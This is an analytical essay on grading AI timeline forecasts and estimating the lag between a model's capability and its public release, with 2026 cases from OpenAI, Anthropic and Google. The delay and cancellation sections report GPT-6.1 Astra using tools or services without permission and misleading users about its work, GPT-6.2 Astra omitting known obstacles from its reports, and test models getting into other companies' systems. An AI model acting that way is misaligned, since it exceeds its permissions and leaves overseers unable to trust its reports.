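The scores differ by 0.41 because Ben gave the observed result 1.5 times the probability that Ana did (0.9/0.6). This is weak evidence in his favour, and one event can reverse it. Suppose Ana had given 15% to the next six months and Ben 5%. If the event happens in that period, Ana scores ln 0.15, or −1.90, and Ben scores ln 0.05, or −3.00. If it does not, Ana falls to ln 0.45, or −0.80, and Ben to ln 0.85, or −0.16. The final score replaces the earlier one because it evaluates the same forecast with more information.

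This works for the team's own forecasts of automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would automate coding by November 2027, while Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. If it hasn't happened by November 2027, Kokotajlo will score ln 0.5, or −0.69. Lifland will score better because his probability for that date was between 10% and 50%.

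However, the team also said in August that its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government forced companies to slow down, the forecasts would arguably no longer apply and couldn't be scored. It is fair for a forecaster to set such a condition beforehand, but it needs clear criteria for when it applies. Otherwise, any safety rule or delayed launch could be used to excuse a missed forecast. The team admitted that it had not been clear about this assumption before, so the condition can't be used to excuse misses in its older forecasts.

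The test T forecast can't get this kind of interim score because the forecaster named only one date, 30 June 2027, and gave no probability for a release before December. If he had also given a cumulative probability of release by the end of each quarter, the 11 months without a release would already improve or worsen his score.

### "Almost right" and "just off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes how they defended forecasts that had failed. Some said they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said they were only wrong about the timing and the event was still coming. Tetlock noticed that experts whose forecasts had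 come true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

These defences are common in arguments about AI 2027. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls a result that was a month late and three points short "remarkably accurate". Kokotajlo wrote in August that events were still roughly on track and "just going a bit slower". A sceptic who has predicted a plateau in AI progress for several years could equally say that the plateau is just taking longer to arrive.

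People who grade their own forecasts have the strongest reasons to accept such defences, and may do so without noticing. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when three methods of predicting automated coding gave similar dates. The team noted in a footnote that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when choosing the inputs, although it had tried, with one exception, not to look at the results first.

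Sometimes the defences are fair. Tetlock accepted that some failed forecasts had come very close. When he tried giving experts partial credit for their explanations, the gap between his better and worse forecasters narrowed but did not close. A forecast can also be useful even if its date is wrong. Someone who read AI 2027 and prepared for AI systems to become skilled hackers in early 2027 would still have been well prepared if it happened that autumn, and perhaps better prepared than someone who had expected it in 2040.

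Before giving a forecast credit for a near miss, a grader should compare it with a prediction of no change. The best score was already 72% when the team forecast 85%. The result was 74.5%, so a prediction of no change would have been closer than the team's forecast.

A forecaster who was "just off on timing" deserves as much credit as the probability he gave to later dates. The invented distribution from the beginning gave 20% to 2027 and 15% to 2028. If the event happens in 2028, the forecast's logarithmic score is ln 0.15, only slightly worse than the ln 0.20 it would have received for 2027. A forecaster who had put all of his probability on 2027 would get minus infinity, the worst possible score, despite being only a year off.

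Another rule does give credit for being close. It applies the squared scoring described earlier to each year's running total, with an outcome of 0 before the year of the event and 1 from that year on, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. From 2025 to 2030, the invented distribution, from a forecaster who was unsure of the year, scores 0.71. A forecaster who was certain of 2027, and so was only a year out, scores 1, and one who was certain that nothing would happen by 2030 scores 3.

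The pace multiplier builds the timing defence into the grading. As long as AI has not automated coding, events are by definition less than 21 months into the scenario, so the formula always gives a future date. If coding were still not automated in January 2028 and the pace had fallen to 50%, the new date would be October 2028. A grader could keep moving the date for years without ever finding that the scenario had failed. To prevent that, the team would have to treat each converted date as a new forecast with its own deadline, and record a miss if December 2027 passes without automated coding.

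## How long does public release take once a capability exists?

AI 2027 mostly predicts what AI systems will be able to do inside a company. The forecast about test T comes true only if a company also releases its model to the public, so it depends on the release lag, the time from reaching a capability threshold to public release. For recent AI models, the lag has ranged from about a month to more than half a year, and some models are never released.

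To measure a lag, we need to know when a model first had the ability, and companies seldom publish that date. The earliest known date for GPT-4 is when its training ended, for o3 it is when a score was announced, and for GPT-6 Astra it is when OpenAI gave a warning. The last two models existed before anyone outside the company heard about them, so their true lags are longer than those in the table.

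| Model | First evidence of the capability | Restricted release | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Outside testers, from August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Test scores, 20 December 2024 | Outside testers, December 2024 | 16 April 2025, as a different model | 117 days |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Gold-medal score, 19 July 2025 | None announced | No product identified as this model | Unknown |
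| Claude Mythos Preview | Announcement, April 2026 | Chosen organisations, April 2026 | June 2026, through a later model, Claude Fable 5 | About 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Warning about its hacking ability, 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, with limits on hacking | About 1 month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Proof, 5 September 2026 | None announced | Still unreleased on 6 October | At least 31 days |
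| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, by September 2026 | None announced | Cancelled | Never released |

The GPT-4 dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, and Guzman's (2023) *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, which reported the launch. GPT-4 launched between 195 and 225 days after training finished, depending on the day in August when it finished. The company in the test T case has 211 days.

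The release of the Olympiad model is harder to date. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that it would not release a model this good at mathematics for many months. It never gave the model a product name. On 27 November the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which by its own account also solved five of the six, for anyone to download. If that claim is right, the public had this ability within 131 days of OpenAI's announcement, though from a different company.

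Astra's public release has no exact date either. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". OpenAI's list of releases shows a worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October. A forecast that requires free access could not have come true before then, and its judge would have to check which GPT-6 model free users got.

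OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol also began to appear in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window for paying customers about a week after its launch.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it released

A company can release a model under the announced name without releasing everything it announced. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports an o3 preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Four months later, OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it was releasing was a different model from the preview.

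| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 75.7% with limited computing; 87.5% with about 172 times as much | 41% at low reasoning effort; 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, in OpenAI's own test with heavy computing | About 10%, in Epoch AI's test |

At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong (ARC Prize, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%. At high effort it returned 37 answers, of which 82% were right. ARC Prize left that figure off its leaderboard because the easier puzzles tended to come back first, so its closeness to the preview's score is misleading.

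OpenAI had made several changes that could have lowered the score. The released model had less computing power for each puzzle, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model on it directly. The scores don't show how much each change mattered.

At ordinary settings, the released version of o3 may be almost as capable on FrontierMath as the preview was. The Decoder reported that the preview scored 25.2%, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the released version scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's research chief had said that the higher score used "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The two tests may also have used different problems, since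 BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as contrasting an earlier set of 180 problems with a later one of 290. With sets of those sizes, the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

A forecast in December 2024 that the public would have o3 by the following June was right, but o3's release did not count toward a forecast that the public would have a model scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 by then. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, above the o3 preview's best result. The public may therefore have waited as long as a year for a model as capable as the preview on this test, three times as long as it waited for a model named o3.

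### An ability withheld from the public

OpenAI deliberately held back some of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability from the public release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) relays OpenAI's score of 100% for the model on ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. But the version the public can buy refuses advanced hacking requests.

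OpenAI tightened these limits with the next release. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals is available only to a small, separately approved group. OpenAI admits that the safeguards may also hinder legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). One user quoted by TechRadar called GPT-5.6 Sol "the only model usable for cybersecurity research". This is only one user's complaint, but if it is fair, the public's access to this ability has shrunk while the models have improved.

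A forecast that "the public will be able to use Astra" came true in September 2026. The release did not fulfil a forecast that "the public will be able to use an AI that breaks into well-protected systems", and OpenAI has given no date for lifting the limits. Such limits could also lower a public version's score on test T. If three of the 41 tasks that the internal model solved were hacking tasks, a public version that refused them would score 38, or 76%.

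### What sets the lag

Safety work took up most of the lag before GPT-4's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions and found that they could not copy themselves and acquire resources, but it never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. Like product tuning, safety work makes the released model different from the one most testers saw.

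Security failures can hold up models that are still in training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which test versions of their models got into other companies' systems. A training pause delays both the capability and its release, without lengthening the time between them.

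Some abilities are too expensive to sell. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the o3 preview cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles at the lower computing setting, or about $17 each. If cost rises in proportion to computing, the higher setting would have cost about $1.1 million. OpenAI did not offer that much computing with the released o3.

A company can also release a cheaper model alongside the expensive one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two such models 19 days after Astra's launch. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later, and OpenAI describes it as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price per token. Such releases are a quick route to wide use, but a model that only comes near Astra's capability may not meet a forecast's fixed threshold.

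OpenAI told its users that it will generally retire models two generations back to free up computing power for newer ones. It will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, 167 days after the launch. So a forecast that a model "will be available on 31 December" can be wrong even if a forecast that it "will have been released by 31 December" is right.

Governments can also add a step before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability, and the system card included the results. Such tests lengthen the lag only if the company waits for them. A regulator that must approve a release can delay it until its review ends, but no American regulator had to approve GPT-4 or o3.

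### Delay or cancellation

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. At the end of September, Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped the launch. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's behavior. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and persist when it met an obstacle, but in tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more prone than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done.

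Origo adds that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and use it in later products. On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled or only delayed depends on what the forecast named:

- If it named GPT-6.1 Astra, the release was cancelled.
- If it named "the next version of Astra", the release was between 17 and 47 days late, depending on the day in October that OpenAI had in mind.
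- If it named a level of ability, the release was probably late by about the same amount, though outsiders never had GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with its successor.

According to the system card that thezvi quotes, the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. So a forecaster can't assume that a company will delay every model with a given fault, or that a delay will last until the fault is fixed.

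### Why the average lag is too short

Estimating a release lag by averaging the lags of earlier models leaves out every model that the developer cancelled or is still holding back, because a model's lag is known only once it has come out.

Suppose ten models reach a threshold on the same day. Their developers release four after two months, three after six months and one after a year, and never release the other two. The average lag of the eight released models is 4.75 months, and seven of them came out within seven months, which is 88% of the released models but only 70% of all ten. Leaving out unreleased models causes a larger error when the models are recent. Four months after the threshold, an observer would see four releases, each with a lag of two months, and might conclude that two months is normal.

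The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical research, also takes account of the models that are still waiting. At each release, it multiplies the share of models still unreleased by

1 − d/n

where d is the number of models released at that point and n is the number that were still waiting just before it. A model that has been waiting for three months counts in n for those three months and then drops out, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it.

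In an example with six models, three were released after one, two and four months. Two are still unreleased, one after three months and the other after six, and the developer cancelled the last after six weeks. The share still unreleased after four months is 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 44%, so the estimated chance of release within four months is 56%. Counting only the released models would give 100%.

The cancelled model has to stay in n because it will never come out. If the forecaster drops it at six weeks, as though it might still be released later, the estimate rises to 69%, so it matters whether a developer has delayed a model or cancelled it. The method is also valid only if the models still waiting are otherwise like those that came out, which is doubtful if companies hold back the most dangerous ones.

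No calculation of the lag between capability and release can include models that outsiders never hear about. Companies have little reason to announce an internal model they don't intend to sell, and some reason to announce one shortly before its launch, so the public record probably contains too many short lags. OpenAI's mathematics results are an exception, since the company published them with no release date for the model.

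### The COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States went through similar stages, whose dates are much clearer. On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it for emergency use on 11 December, and the first doses went mainly to health workers and people in care homes. By 19 April 2021, every state had opened vaccination to all adults.

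That was 161 days after the first results. The regulator's decision took 32 of those days, and most of the rest were spent making and distributing enough doses. Even then, eligible people could not always get an appointment that week.

On 16 September 2020, Robert Redfield, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told a Senate committee that a COVID-19 vaccine would first be available in November or December, in very limited supply. He expected it to be generally available in the late second or third quarter of 2021. President Trump said the same day that Redfield was mistaken and that the vaccine would be generally available sooner.

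The first part of Redfield's forecast came true on time, but vaccination started slowly. The government had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December and reached about 2.8 million. Eligibility still opened at least a month earlier than Redfield had expected, though anyone who extrapolated from the pace at New Year would have moved his second date back, perhaps by a long way. The early success was weak evidence about the second part because a different process controlled it, and the slow first weeks were a poor guide to how fast supply would grow.

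Healthy adults waited for the vaccine because doses were scarce, and the wait ended once there were enough. Serving an AI model also gets easier as a company adds computers, so the vaccine is a fair comparison for a lag caused by cost. It is a poor comparison for Astra's hacking ability, because OpenAI restricts Astra over what some customers might do with it, and more computers won't change that.

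### Competition and danger

Competition gives companies a reason to release quickly, and OpenAI worried about this before it launched GPT-4. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect the race between AI developers, according to the GPT-4 system card. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI said concern about racing was one reason it had already taken six months before the launch, but it did not wait another six.

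Events in 2026 are good evidence that rivalry still keeps release lags short. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after giving it the company's highest risk rating for hacking. It was selling a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of dropping that model's launch. Bloomberg notes that the replacement came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised it as beating Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

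OpenAI's frequent launches are weaker evidence of a short lag. Between 9 July and 17 November, it launched new GPT models or extended them to more users seven times, about once every three weeks. But a company that finishes a model every three weeks and holds each one for six months would also launch one every three weeks.

The opposite view is that lags will grow as models become more dangerous. The most direct evidence is the cancelled launch, in which OpenAI gave up a planned product because of the model's behaviour, even though a rival was competing for the same customers. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations at first. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, its measure of how far a model could speed up AI research. thezvi reports that OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and tightening access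 to the less restricted versions, but still released the model.

Both views fit the 2026 cases if they apply to different things. Competition has kept the wait for new products short, while the wait for dangerous abilities has become long or indefinite. Most customers don't need a model that will hack for them, so a company can launch the product and withhold that ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. This works only when the danger is limited to requests the model can refuse. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults could appear in any long task, so OpenAI couldn't separate out a safe part to sell and held back the whole model.

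The lag for test T therefore depends partly on what its 50 tasks involve. If they are ordinary office work, the company has a strong commercial reason to release the model soon, unless it finds a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's. If many are hacking or laboratory tasks, the company may still release the model on time, but in a version that can't score 80%.

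## How should an early partial success change the probability of release?

A forecaster who has judged the early score and studied past release lags still has to combine them into one probability. The simplest model is an addition:

release date = capability date + release lag

Nobody knows either quantity in advance, so the forecaster spreads probability over both. She takes each possible capability date, multiplies its probability by the chance that the lag will fit in the time left, and adds up the results:

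P(release by D) = Σ P(C = c) × P(L ≤ D − c | C = c)

D is the deadline, C is the capability date, and c is a possible value of C. L is the lag, and D − c is the time left. The vertical bar means "given", and it is needed because the lag may depend on when the capability arrives. A capability date after the deadline adds nothing to the sum. If a company never releases its model, the lag is infinite, so it is always longer than the time left.

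### Test T before and after the announcement

Suppose the forecaster had made these estimates for test T, with its deadline of 30 June 2027, before the company's announcement, counting the lag until any company releases a model that good:

| A model first reaches 80% | Probability | Time left | Chance that the lag fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 December 2026 | 20% | 7 months | 70% | 14% |
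| Around the end of January 2027 | 30% | 5 months | 55% | 16.5% |
| Around mid-May 2027 | 20% | 1.5 months | 20% | 4% |
| Too late | 30% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 34.5% |

The forecast starts at 34.5%, even though she gives a 70% chance that some model will reach the threshold in time.

On 1 December the company reports 41 solved tasks. If outsiders confirm the result beyond doubt, only the first row remains possible and the forecast rises to 70%. The size of the rise depends on how surprising the result was. A forecaster who had given the four rows probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% would have started at 55% and risen to the same 70%.

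Philosophers call this step conditionalization. The forecaster treats the evidence as certain and adopts the probabilities she had previously assigned on the assumption that it was true. But the company's report isn't certain, since 41 may have been its best run or may include answers the model found by cheating. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the result holds up. If it doesn't, the other three rows share all the probability, in proportions of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, and the chance of release is 25.6%. The forecast is then

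0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 25.6% = 61%

This calculation uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as a generalization of conditionalization to uncertain evidence. The philosopher Borut Trpin calls it a common prescription for such cases. The rule assumes that the news changes only the chance that the result is real, not the 70% or the 25.6%.

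Further tests can change the 80% probability that the model has the ability. Suppose an outsider runs test T once, and a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, while a model without it would pass 18% of the time. A pass would raise the 80% to 95% and the forecast to 68%. A failure would lower the 80% to 33% and the forecast to 40%. That is still above the forecast's starting point, because one failed run does not completely outweigh the company's report.

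The company's decision to announce the result may also be evidence about the lag. Suppose companies announce 60% of the models they will release within seven months and 30% of the rest. For a confirmed result, the chance of release would then be 82% instead of 70%. This adjustment needs care, because OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof without giving a release date for the model.

### When a stronger model is harder to release

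Now suppose the company decides the ability is dangerous, and the chance that it will release this model within seven months falls from 70% to 40%. With an 80% chance that the result holds up, the forecast is 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 25.6%, or about 37%, only slightly above the 34.5% forecast before the early result.

The company's score raises the forecast and the danger lowers it, and the two changes nearly cancel out. If the forecaster had known from the beginning that a model this early would have only a 40% chance of release in time, she would have started at 28.5%, six points below her original figure. The company's score raises that to 37%. If she also expects companies to hold back later models with the same ability, and cuts their chances in the same proportion, the result is 35%. If this model's chance of release in time were below about 37%, the forecast would be off track even though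 the ability had come early.

Anthropic's recent decisions are a real example of such a link, in which a model's greater capability delayed its release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for "more capable models".

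*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next model. Anthropic moved that stage from November to January. The Associated Press reports the same in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Johnson instead presents the six weeks as a delay to a release.

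For test T, where the ability probably exists already, only a pause in release would matter much. If the company announced a six-week pause on 1 December, about five and a half months would remain for the rest of the lag. Interpolating between 55% for five months and 70% for seven gives about 59%, so release would still be more likely than not after a confirmed result.

Outsiders can't easily check such delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. It accepts that something was delayed, because the company's stock market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept launching products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to the same post, Amodei has said that Anthropic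 held back Mythos from February to June, which is about four months. Outsiders counting from its announcement in April would calculate about two months.

Google also held back its strongest model, allowing only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Together with Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, this is fairly good evidence that more capable models now tend to take longer to reach the public. It is weaker evidence of how much longer, since some of these waits have not ended.

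Governments can create the same link. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The model launched publicly about two weeks later, on 9 July. Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a government order of 12 June. Such orders can stop several companies at once, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a rival's model as an independent second chance for test T.

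An early capability can also come with a short lag before release. If the company found a cheaper way to train, its model may be early and inexpensive to serve. If the company reached 82% by using enormous amounts of computing on each task, as OpenAI did with the o3 preview, customers may wait a long time for anything as good. The forecaster needs to find out why the result came early before she applies an average lag.

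### The effect of waiting

Return to the case in which outsiders have confirmed the result and there is no special danger. The forecaster expects 35% of lags to end within three months and 70% within seven. If there has been no release by 1 March 2027, she can rule out the lags of up to three months. Of the remaining 65%, 35 points still fit before the deadline, so the chance of release is

(0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 54%

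In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, the 65% is a value of the survival function, the share still waiting that the Kaplan–Meier method estimates. The same calculation works for other dates:

| No release by | Share of lags already over | Chance of release by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 0% | 70% |
| Mid-January | 20% | 63% |
| 1 March | 35% | 54% |
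| 1 May | 55% | 33% |
| End of 30 June | 70% | 0% |

The forecast falls below its original 34.5% shortly before 1 May. Until then it is on track even if the company says nothing.

People often find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied cases such as waiting for a bus that may not come. As the wait goes on, the chance that the bus will come at all falls, but the chance that it will come in the next few minutes can rise. Test T is similar. From 1 March to 1 May, the chance of a release within the next two months rises from 31% to 33%, while the chance of one by the deadline falls from 54% to 33%. So a forecaster can be right that a release soon has become slightly more likely and still have to lower the forecast for the deadline.

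Months without a release can also be evidence that the company is holding the model back. Suppose that on 1 December there was a 75% chance that the company considered the model ordinary and a 25% chance that it considered it dangerous. If the company considers the model ordinary, the chance of release is 45% within three months and 80% within seven. If it considers the model dangerous, the figures are 5% and 40%. The weighted averages are the same 35% and 70% as before. After three months without a release, the chance that the company considers the model dangerous rises from 25% to 37%.

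The forecaster would replace this gradual decline if she learned something definite, such as a launch date. But even official news can be ambiguous. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. The difference matters to a forecast with a deadline only if the delay might end in time, because a model released a week after the deadline counts the same as one that never comes out.

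### Should later milestones move too?

Suppose the forecaster also expects a model to pass a harder test, U, a year after the first model passes T. Her median date for T was the end of January 2027, so the company's result came about two months early. How far she should move U depends on the reason:

| Why T came early | New date for U |
|---|---|
| A one-off, such as training aimed at test T | End of January 2028, unchanged |
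| A lasting head start of two months | Start of December 2027 |
| Research that is now twice as fast | Start of June 2027 |

With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for these explanations, U moves 2.2 months earlier on average. The shift varies widely, from no change in the most likely case to eight months earlier in the fastest.

A shared cause such as faster research should bring forward every later milestone that depends on research. The best public evidence of faster research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About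 Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The cause of an early success matters as much as its speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible for the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that is right, the cause will still be there when Anthropic trains its next model, and better models may strengthen it. If the cause were instead a trick that helped with only one test, there would be no reason to expect its effect to last.

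The speed-up may be partly specific to Anthropic. Its models' scores on the company's version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, but METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. At 1.4 times the earlier rate, the year between T and U would shrink to 8.6 months instead of about six. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Either way, a forecaster should be slower to move the dates for Anthropic's rivals.

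Faster research is also more certain to change when capabilities arrive than when they are released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes visible when METR includes internal models. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Someone forecasting what the public will be able to use should therefore adjust the dates of later events less than someone forecasting what Anthropic will have built.

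Policy could also weaken the shared cause. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches says Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. If Congress did so, a fast model would speed up its successors less.

Even a one-off result should raise the probability of some milestones, because they depend on the same model. If one company has built a model that can pass test T, however it did so, it becomes more likely that a million people will use such a model by the end of 2027. The result shouldn't raise the probability of the forecast about test U unless the model, or what the company learned from it, helps somebody pass U.

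### Many reports of the same finding

METR's finding reached readers through the Associated Press, The Indian Express, several blogs and many social media posts. These all relied on the same report, so someone who became slightly more confident after each one would end up far too confident. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates the mistake with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but not as good as two independent investigations.

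Counting the same report twice would distort the test T forecast as well. The forecaster began with a 20% chance that a model would have the ability by 1 December, and the company's report raised it to 80%. This moved the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold increase. If she then reads a news article that only repeats the report and multiplies by 16 again, the odds become 64:1, or 98%, and the forecast rises from 61% to 69%. The forecast should have stayed at 61%, because the article gave her no new evidence.

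*Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) points out that sources may agree without copying each other because they use similar methods. In its example, three sources would all contain the same true fact 30% of the time if they were independent, but they do so 50% of the time. Similarly, two laboratories that test a model with the same faulty harness could both get 82% without seeing each other's work.

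If each of n results has the same correlation ρ with every other, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, calls this the effective count. Six reports with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent reports, and six with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reports would be worth less than two.

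A second analysis of the same data is more useful than a news article, but less useful than new data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company planned to publish its own analysis. Anthropic's analysis could reveal a mistake in METR's calculations, but if the internal scores are misleading, both analyses could be wrong in the same way. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

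It is also easy to count evidence twice when using other people's forecasts. thezvi writes that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. A forecaster who has already moved her dates after reading the report shouldn't move them again because those people did, unless they noticed something she missed. The same goes for Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' November comparison with AI 2027, which depends on METR's estimate.

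### The inputs are guesses

It is partly right to object that 61% is no better than a direct guess, because all these probabilities are guesses. Combining them doesn't give the forecaster new information, and nobody has enough comparable releases to measure the lag well. If five out of seven similar models had come out within seven months, the Wilson interval for the underlying chance would run from 36% to 92%. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast could be anywhere from 34% to 79%.

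A direct guess depends on the same unknowns, but it hides them. With the model, the forecaster can vary the inputs and see which ones matter. This table keeps the chance of release at 25.6% if the result doesn't hold up:

| Chance that the result holds up | 40% chance of release in time | 55% | 70% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 43% | 52% | 61% |
| 80% | 37% | 49% | 61% | 73% |
| 95% | 39% | 54% | 68% | 82% |

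In the middle row, a ten-point change in the chance of release in time changes the forecast by eight points. Starting from 61%, a ten-point change in the chance that the result holds up changes the forecast by only about 4.4 points. Changing the 25.6% by ten points would change the forecast by two points.

The early result also raises the forecast by at least 20 points when all the lag estimates shift by 15 points in the same direction. If each chance in the original table were 15 points higher, the forecast would start at 45% and rise to 75% after the company's report. If each were 15 points lower, it would start at 24% and rise to 47%. The level of the forecast is very uncertain, but most of the rise disappears only if the ability itself delays release, for example because it is dangerous or enormously expensive to run.

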